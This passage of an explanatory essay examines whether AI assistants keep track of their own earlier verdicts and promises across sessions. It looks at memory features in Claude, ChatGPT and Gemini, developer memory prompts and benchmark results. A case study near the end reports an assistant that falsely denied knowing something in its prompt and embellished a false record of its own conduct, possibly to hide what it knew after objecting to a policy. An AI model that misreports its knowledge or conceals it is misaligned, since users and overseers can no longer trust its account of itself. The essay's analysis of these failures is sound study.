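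The best score was 65.1%. The paper's abstract gives this as the score of a GPT-5.4 agent, but its results section gives it as an average across models for one setup, in which the agent can switch on periodic nudges. Agents with a running to-do list averaged 62.8% and raised the fewest false alarms of the competitive setups. When an agent could see a task's cue only by checking a source other than the clock, such as an inbox, even the best setup caught only 15.8%. An assistant that knows it made a promise may therefore still never check the tenant's email for the date that determines the appeal deadline.

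### What the tenant can count on

None of these studies followed a promise that a model made freely in one session into a later session. Chen and colleagues come closest, but they constructed the histories that contained the assistant's offers. So we can only infer the tenant's chances.

For her to get the reminder, the software has to save the promise, return it when she asks about a letter, and show it as still open, and the model has to mention it. If each step worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, she would get the reminder about 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The 90% is a made-up figure. Several of the rates above are lower, though many come from small models or deliberately hard tests. A developer can remove some of the risk by putting every open promise, with its date, into the prompt at the start of a session instead of relying on a search to find it.

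If the June assistant finds an entry it doesn't trust, it can still ask, "I have a note that I offered to remind you about the appeal deadline. Do you still need that?" By asking, the assistant treats the note as testimony, but it also does most of what the promise required, because it reminds the tenant of the deadline.

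## What current assistants and agent tools do with stored statements

Whether the tenant's assistant can find its May statements in June depends on which product she uses and on settings she may never have opened. Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini can all draw on past conversations. Each also keeps a shorter record, mostly about the user, that can easily omit the assistant's own verdicts and promises. All three companies changed how their assistant's memory works during 2026.

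### Whose words the products keep

One Claude feature lets users on paid plans ask it to search their earlier conversations. Willison's *Claude Memory* (2025) cites an outside analysis by Shlok Khemani, who found soon after the launch that this feature searched the raw conversations and kept no summaries of them. If that is still true, a tenant who asks "What did you tell me about the notice?" can get back Claude's exact words.

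The other feature, which Anthropic calls memory, is a set of short topic files that Claude writes during a chat, often without being asked. *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* lists what the files cover, including the user's role, the people in her life, her preferences and her ongoing work. The list doesn't include Claude's own advice or promises. The tenant's file might record that she is disputing a notice, but nothing in the description suggests that it would record Claude's conclusions about the dispute.

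Privacy rules can also keep the reasons for a verdict out of an assistant's notes. Claude doesn't save sensitive information such as a user's health unless she opts in, and it never saves her immigration status, even if she asks. If the May verdict had depended on either fact, the June assistant's notes might describe the dispute but omit the detail that decided it.

ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of saved facts. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the company added a background process in 2025, called dreaming, that goes through a user's chat history and works out what to carry forward. In 2026, it rebuilt the memory system around that process. OpenAI judges the result by whether ChatGPT recalls what the user told it, follows the user's preferences and keeps up with the passage of time, and none of these goals concerns what ChatGPT told the user.

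ChatGPT can also use past chats as a source, so its earlier replies could be available to it. But according to Willison, Khemani found in September 2025 that the prompt included only the user's messages from recent conversations. Willison was glad of this because he starts a fresh chat when a model's reasoning goes wrong, and he did not want that reasoning carried into the new one. OpenAI has since changed the design, and it does not specify whether dreaming also uses ChatGPT's replies.

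Under the 2025 arrangement, the June assistant would have seen the tenant's question about the notice but not the verdict or the promise. Not seeing the verdict has an advantage, because the assistant would have to count the days itself, but the promise would be lost.

Gemini keeps saved facts and requests, such as "Remember that I don't own a car", an example from Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. It also consults past chats without being asked. In *Make the switch*, Sanglaji (2026) describes a user who once compared hotels in Barcelona with Gemini. When she plans the trip, Gemini can build the itinerary around the neighbourhood she chose. Gemini carries forward her decision, although it probably did much of the comparing. Google doesn't specify how much Gemini retrieves of its own replies from past chats.

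### How the record reaches the model

When Claude searches past chats, the search appears in the conversation as a tool call, and Claude's references link to the original chats. The tenant can open the May session and read the verdict with the question that prompted it. Willison contrasted this with ChatGPT, which at the time added details of past conversations to the start of every new one without showing the user. Claude's topic files work more like ChatGPT's approach. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes Claude as starting from what it already knows, and users can read or edit the files in their settings.

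ChatGPT may now list sources under a reply, with links to the past chat, saved memory or email that contributed to it, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor. Shared links omit the list, so if the tenant sent a housing adviser a shared link to the conversation, the adviser could not see which stored material had shaped the answer.

*Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) explains that Gemini searches the user's Google data, which can include her past Gemini chats. Software then condenses the results by selecting and combining them, because a user's emails and photos alone often exceed the million tokens that the model can take in. The user may see the word "Personalizing" while this happens. According to Google's *Personal Intelligence*, Gemini then tries to explain what it used, and she can ask if it doesn't.

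9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out ‘Past Chats’ personalization to free users* (2026) suggests asking Gemini "Did you use any info from past chats". But the reply is also generated text and can be wrong, as Waites's agent was about its own summary. Labels that the software attaches can also be wrong, and Google warns that Gemini may sometimes show "Your saved info" by mistake.

| | What can bring back the assistant's own words | What the user sees | What she can bring from another company's assistant |
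|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Search of past chats, on paid plans | A tool call and links to the chats | A pasted list of facts and preferences |
| ChatGPT | Past chats, though the 2025 analysis found only the user's messages | Sources under the reply, possibly incomplete | OpenAI's memory help page describes no import |
| Gemini | Past chats | A progress indicator, and sometimes an explanation | A pasted list, and whole chat histories |

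The user and the model can receive different information about a stored statement. A search result identifies the words as coming from an earlier conversation and can show who said them. A condensed sentence placed in the prompt may include neither the source nor the speaker, and a link to the source under the reply helps only the user.

Gemini users can also get an answer without the record by turning personalisation off for a single chat or regenerating a reply without it. This gives the tenant something close to the check suggested earlier, in which the model reads the notice without seeing its May verdict. It works only if the verdict hasn't already come up in the same chat, because Gemini can still use what was said there. Turning personalisation off in May would not have kept the verdict out of the June chat, because Google can still use an unpersonalised chat to personalise later ones.

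### Records that outlast the model

Stored statements routinely remain in use after a different model takes over. Google's personalisation works with every model in Gemini's menu, so two models could answer the same user from the same record. OpenAI designed its new system for use over several years, and it has changed the model behind ChatGPT several times since 2024. Anthropic offers its memory tool with every Claude model since Claude 4, and developers keep the tool's files in their own storage, so a later model can open the same files.

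A change to the memory layer may be a bigger threat. When Anthropic moved users to the current topic files, those who thought Claude had forgotten something had until 9 September 2026 to export their old memory and paste the missing part back in. A tenant could do that only if she noticed what was missing. She would probably notice a lost preference the next time Claude ignored it, but she might not notice a lost promise until the deadline for keeping it had passed.

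A stored line can also remain after the user deletes the conversation it came from. Deleting a chat does not delete the topic entries that Claude made from it. In the older design, which some Enterprise customers still have, deleting a conversation also removes it from the summary. In ChatGPT, a saved memory can remain after the user deletes the original chat. If the tenant deleted the chat in early June, the line "notice invalid" could remain with no transcript to check it against.

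Dreaming changes entries as time passes. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. This is the kind of updating Matthen described. But the date alone doesn't show that the trip took place. The same kind of revision could change the tenant's promise from "will remind her before the deadline" to "reminded her before the deadline" although nobody had. OpenAI gives no example involving a promise, so this is only a risk inferred from the general method.

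Users can move stored records from one company's assistant to another's. Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over* tells users to paste a prepared prompt into their old assistant and copy its answer into Claude's memory settings. The prompt asks for users' instructions, personal details, projects, tools, preferences and corrections, in their own words where possible. It ends with a request for any other stored context, and only that request would cover the assistant's promises. Each entry has a place for the date, but not for who said it.

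Google goes further by letting users upload a complete history from ChatGPT or Claude and continue the old chats in Gemini (*Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*). The Decoder's *Google rolls out Gemini memory in Europe* reports that these tools are now reaching Europe, which Google had at first left out. The user sees an icon beside each imported chat, but Google doesn't describe what the model sees. If the old replies arrive as ordinary assistant turns, Gemini would see another company's answers labeled as its own, much as it would see replies that a developer had invented.

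The earlier argument for adoption was that a rival's assistant would have the words of the promise to the tenant without having made it. That is still true if she pastes the conversation in herself, but less clear if the company has invited her to import it. Sanglaji tells users they can pick up "right where" they left off. Google has not agreed to keep promises made by ChatGPT or Claude, but a tenant who accepts that invitation could reasonably expect Gemini at least to mention a reminder that appears in the imported chat.

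### What developers tell a model about its notes

LangChain, which makes software for building agents, includes a memory prompt in its deepagents package. The software inserts the contents of the agent's memory files into the prompt, followed by a warning that this text may be outdated, incorrect or "written by someone other than the current user". LangChain instructs the model to treat the text as reference material and to prefer the user's message and verified evidence when they conflict with it.

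This instruction favours testimony. With the notice in the context, an agent that followed the instruction would recount the days and drop the May verdict if the count differed. However, the same prompt tells the agent to save what it learns, so the agent itself is the most likely author of the file, and LangChain never mentions this. Some of the prompt's wording also leans towards adoption. It tells the agent to respond to a correction by updating "your instructions", and forbids obeying commands in memory only when they conflict with the user's request, safety policies or checked facts.

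Preferring the user's message to a stored note works well for the promise, because the tenant is the one who can release the assistant from it. It works less well for the verdict, because if she misremembers and writes "you said it was valid", her message outranks a correct note. LangChain does not rank her message against other evidence when the two disagree.

An agent could also lose the promise by following LangChain's advice not to save one-time requests or temporary information. In one of LangChain's examples, a user mentions playing basketball that night, and the agent blocks out the time in his calendar and saves nothing to memory. That is sensible when the agent has a calendar, but the tenant's assistant may not have one. Without a calendar, an agent that classed her reminder as a one-time request would keep no record of it.

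When a developer turns on Anthropic's memory tool, Anthropic automatically instructs the model to check its memory directory for earlier progress before doing anything else, and to assume that its context could disappear at any moment. The instruction contains no warning that the notes might be wrong. For programming projects, Anthropic recommends that each new session read a progress log and a checklist to avoid "retracing earlier decisions". This favours adopting those decisions as commitments, for much the same reason that Bratman gave for leaving settled plans alone.

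Anthropic advises checking earlier, by marking a feature complete only after testing it end to end, so that the log is reliable before anyone reads it. Checking before saving would have caught the tenant's miscount if the May assistant had recounted the days. But it can't catch later changes, such as a second notice from the landlord. LangChain's rule can catch both, but only if the evidence is still available in June and the model looks at it.

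Anthropic also advises developers to delete memory files that nobody has accessed for a long time. A file containing a promise due in six months could easily go unaccessed that long, so developers who follow this advice need an exception for open promises.

A developer could also tell the model not to contradict its previous turns. This would be the strongest form of adoption, and it would make the June assistant repeat the miscount even after finding it. It also wouldn't help with anything missing from the transcript, such as the secret word in hangman. Baldelli and colleagues report that ChatGPT with GPT-5.1, Gemini with Gemini 3 and Claude with Sonnet 4.5 all failed at hosting the game.

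### How assistants speak about what they remember

The three companies publish much less about the words their assistants should use. Google wants Gemini to explain its sources, and Anthropic has Claude cite past chats. Both practices suit testimony because they point the user to the evidence, but neither determines whether the assistant should say "I told you" or "the record shows". The correction controls mainly concern the user's details. A user can correct what is stored about her job or her old company's name, but the companies describe no step in which the assistant tells her that its earlier advice was wrong.

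OpenAI's sample replies show a third way of presenting stored statements. Asked about a camera flash, ChatGPT begins, "I'll verify this against your actual setup", and lists the user's equipment without mentioning any earlier chat. This is natural for facts about the user, since she knows where they came from. But if the June assistant wrote "your notice is invalid" without mentioning the May chat, the tenant couldn't tell whether it had counted the days again or was repeating its earlier answer.

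ChatGPT users can also choose "Don't mention this again", which makes the assistant refer to something less often but doesn't delete the original source. Suppose the tenant chose this option for the dispute because she found the subject upsetting. If the assistant then didn't mention the appeal deadline in June, it might look as if it had disowned its promise, when it was following her request.

Assistants don't always behave as companies intend. Venkatachary lists known problems with Gemini's personalisation, and two of them could affect the tenant. The model sometimes overlooks a correction, for example by recommending a steakhouse a week after the user said she doesn't usually eat steak. It can also confuse dates, such as by treating an upcoming application deadline as past. An assistant that made this mistake about the appeal would miss the deadline even with a perfect record of its promise.

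### A denial with the record in the prompt

In August 2026, a developer who runs her own assistant with a memory layer found that it had denied a memory that was in its prompt. The software retrieves memories for every call and saves the complete prompt, so she could check what the model had received.

On 16 August, she told the assistant that she had finished a course on AI safety. On the evening of 22 August she mentioned the course again and said she didn't know whether the assistant knew about it. It replied that it hadn't known and that it had no memory of conversations before that session. Her statement from 16 August was in the prompt at the time, among earlier turns labelled by speaker. About twenty hours later, during a scheduled run in which nobody had asked it anything, the same system mentioned its retrieved memories and noted that it had discussed the subject with her before.

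The denial was partly defensible because, by Shoemaker's standard, the assistant had no memory of the earlier conversation. But it also claimed to be learning about the course for the first time, which the prompt showed was false. The statement it overlooked was the developer's, so the assistant was denying memory in general, not refusing to take responsibility for something it had said.

That morning, the system had made the opposite mistake. A component that logs the assistant's welfare had recorded a refusal that never took place, and the assistant accepted this as its own memory and added details. The developer corrected the record in the afternoon. Within one day, the system had accepted a false record of its own conduct and denied having a true record of what its user had said, so on that day at least, it had no reliable way of handling its memories.

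She offers four explanations for the denial:

- The model overlooked the memories because they came at the end of a long context.
- It saw them but did not count inserted text as remembering, and so answered a question about what it means by memory.
- It produced a stock sentence, which her remark about not knowing whether it knew had invited.
- It had a reason to hide what it knew. Earlier that evening, draft messages from a study had reached it by accident, announcing that its right to opt out was suspended, and it had objected to all three.

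She considers the last explanation the least supported and notes that all four fit the same facts. The first has some outside support. *Mem2ActBench* (2026) tests whether agents use stored information to fill in the details of a tool call. In its tests, stronger memory systems failed less often to find the evidence and more often to use it once they had it, though failure to find it was still the most common error.

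Renaming the memory section should change the model's behavior if the model was classifying the text as something other than memory, and moving the section should change it if the model was overlooking the text. The developer hasn't yet found a test that varies both the name and the position without confusing their effects. The model readily discussed its memories the next day, which is slight evidence against a fixed view that inserted text isn't memory, but the two situations differed in many ways.

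The frequency is even less certain. Of 88 calls that contained retrieved memories, two matched her search for phrases denying memory, and when she read them, one was a false alarm. That leaves 1 in 88, or 1.1%. Her search may have missed denials phrased differently. Even if it missed none and the calls were independent, a single case would be compatible with a true rate from about 0.03% to 6%. Most calls probably gave the assistant no occasion to discuss its memory, so the rate when a user does raise the subject could be much higher. All of this comes from one person's account of one system she built, and she has published only the relevant sentence from the memory section because the rest is private.

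### How often answers contradict retrieved memories

Yuan, Su and Yao (2026) report the closest published rate in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*. They asked GPT-5-mini 1,540 questions about long conversations from LoCoMo, a benchmark that An also used. They combined three ways of storing the conversations with three ways of searching them, gave the model five retrieved entries per question, and had language models judge the answers.

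The researchers sorted wrong answers by cause. In 11% to 46% of all questions, depending on the setup, the retrieved entries didn't contain enough to answer. In another 4% to 8%, the model had a relevant entry and still answered wrongly. Its answer directly contradicted the retrieved memories in 0.4% to 1.4% of questions, or roughly 6 to 22 of the 1,540.

The developer's 1.1% falls inside that range, but the two figures count different things. Yuan and colleagues looked for factual conflicts, such as a memory that gives March and an answer that gives April. Their method was not designed to find mistakes like "I have no memory of previous conversations," which contradicts the existence of stored entries but not the content of any particular one.

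Their rate also doesn't measure how often a model contradicts its own past statements. The LoCoMo conversations are between two other people, and the prompt presents them that way. The prompt also told the model to answer from the retrieved memories, so the low rate partly reflects the model following instructions. And because the researchers sorted only wrong answers, they did not count cases where a model rightly departed from a bad memory. If the June assistant recounted the days and corrected its May verdict, this measure would leave that out.

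The study does show that this model usually used a relevant entry when given one and asked about it directly. The search method affected accuracy more than the storage method did. Averaged across storage methods, accuracy ranged from 57.1% with a keyword search to 77.2% with a combined search whose results a second model re-ranked. Within most search methods, the choice of storage changed accuracy by only 3 to 8 points, and raw pieces of conversation usually did best. For the tenant, then, the bigger danger is that the assistant never receives its May statements. It would truthfully tell her that it has no record of them, and she could not tell whether the record was missing or the search had failed.
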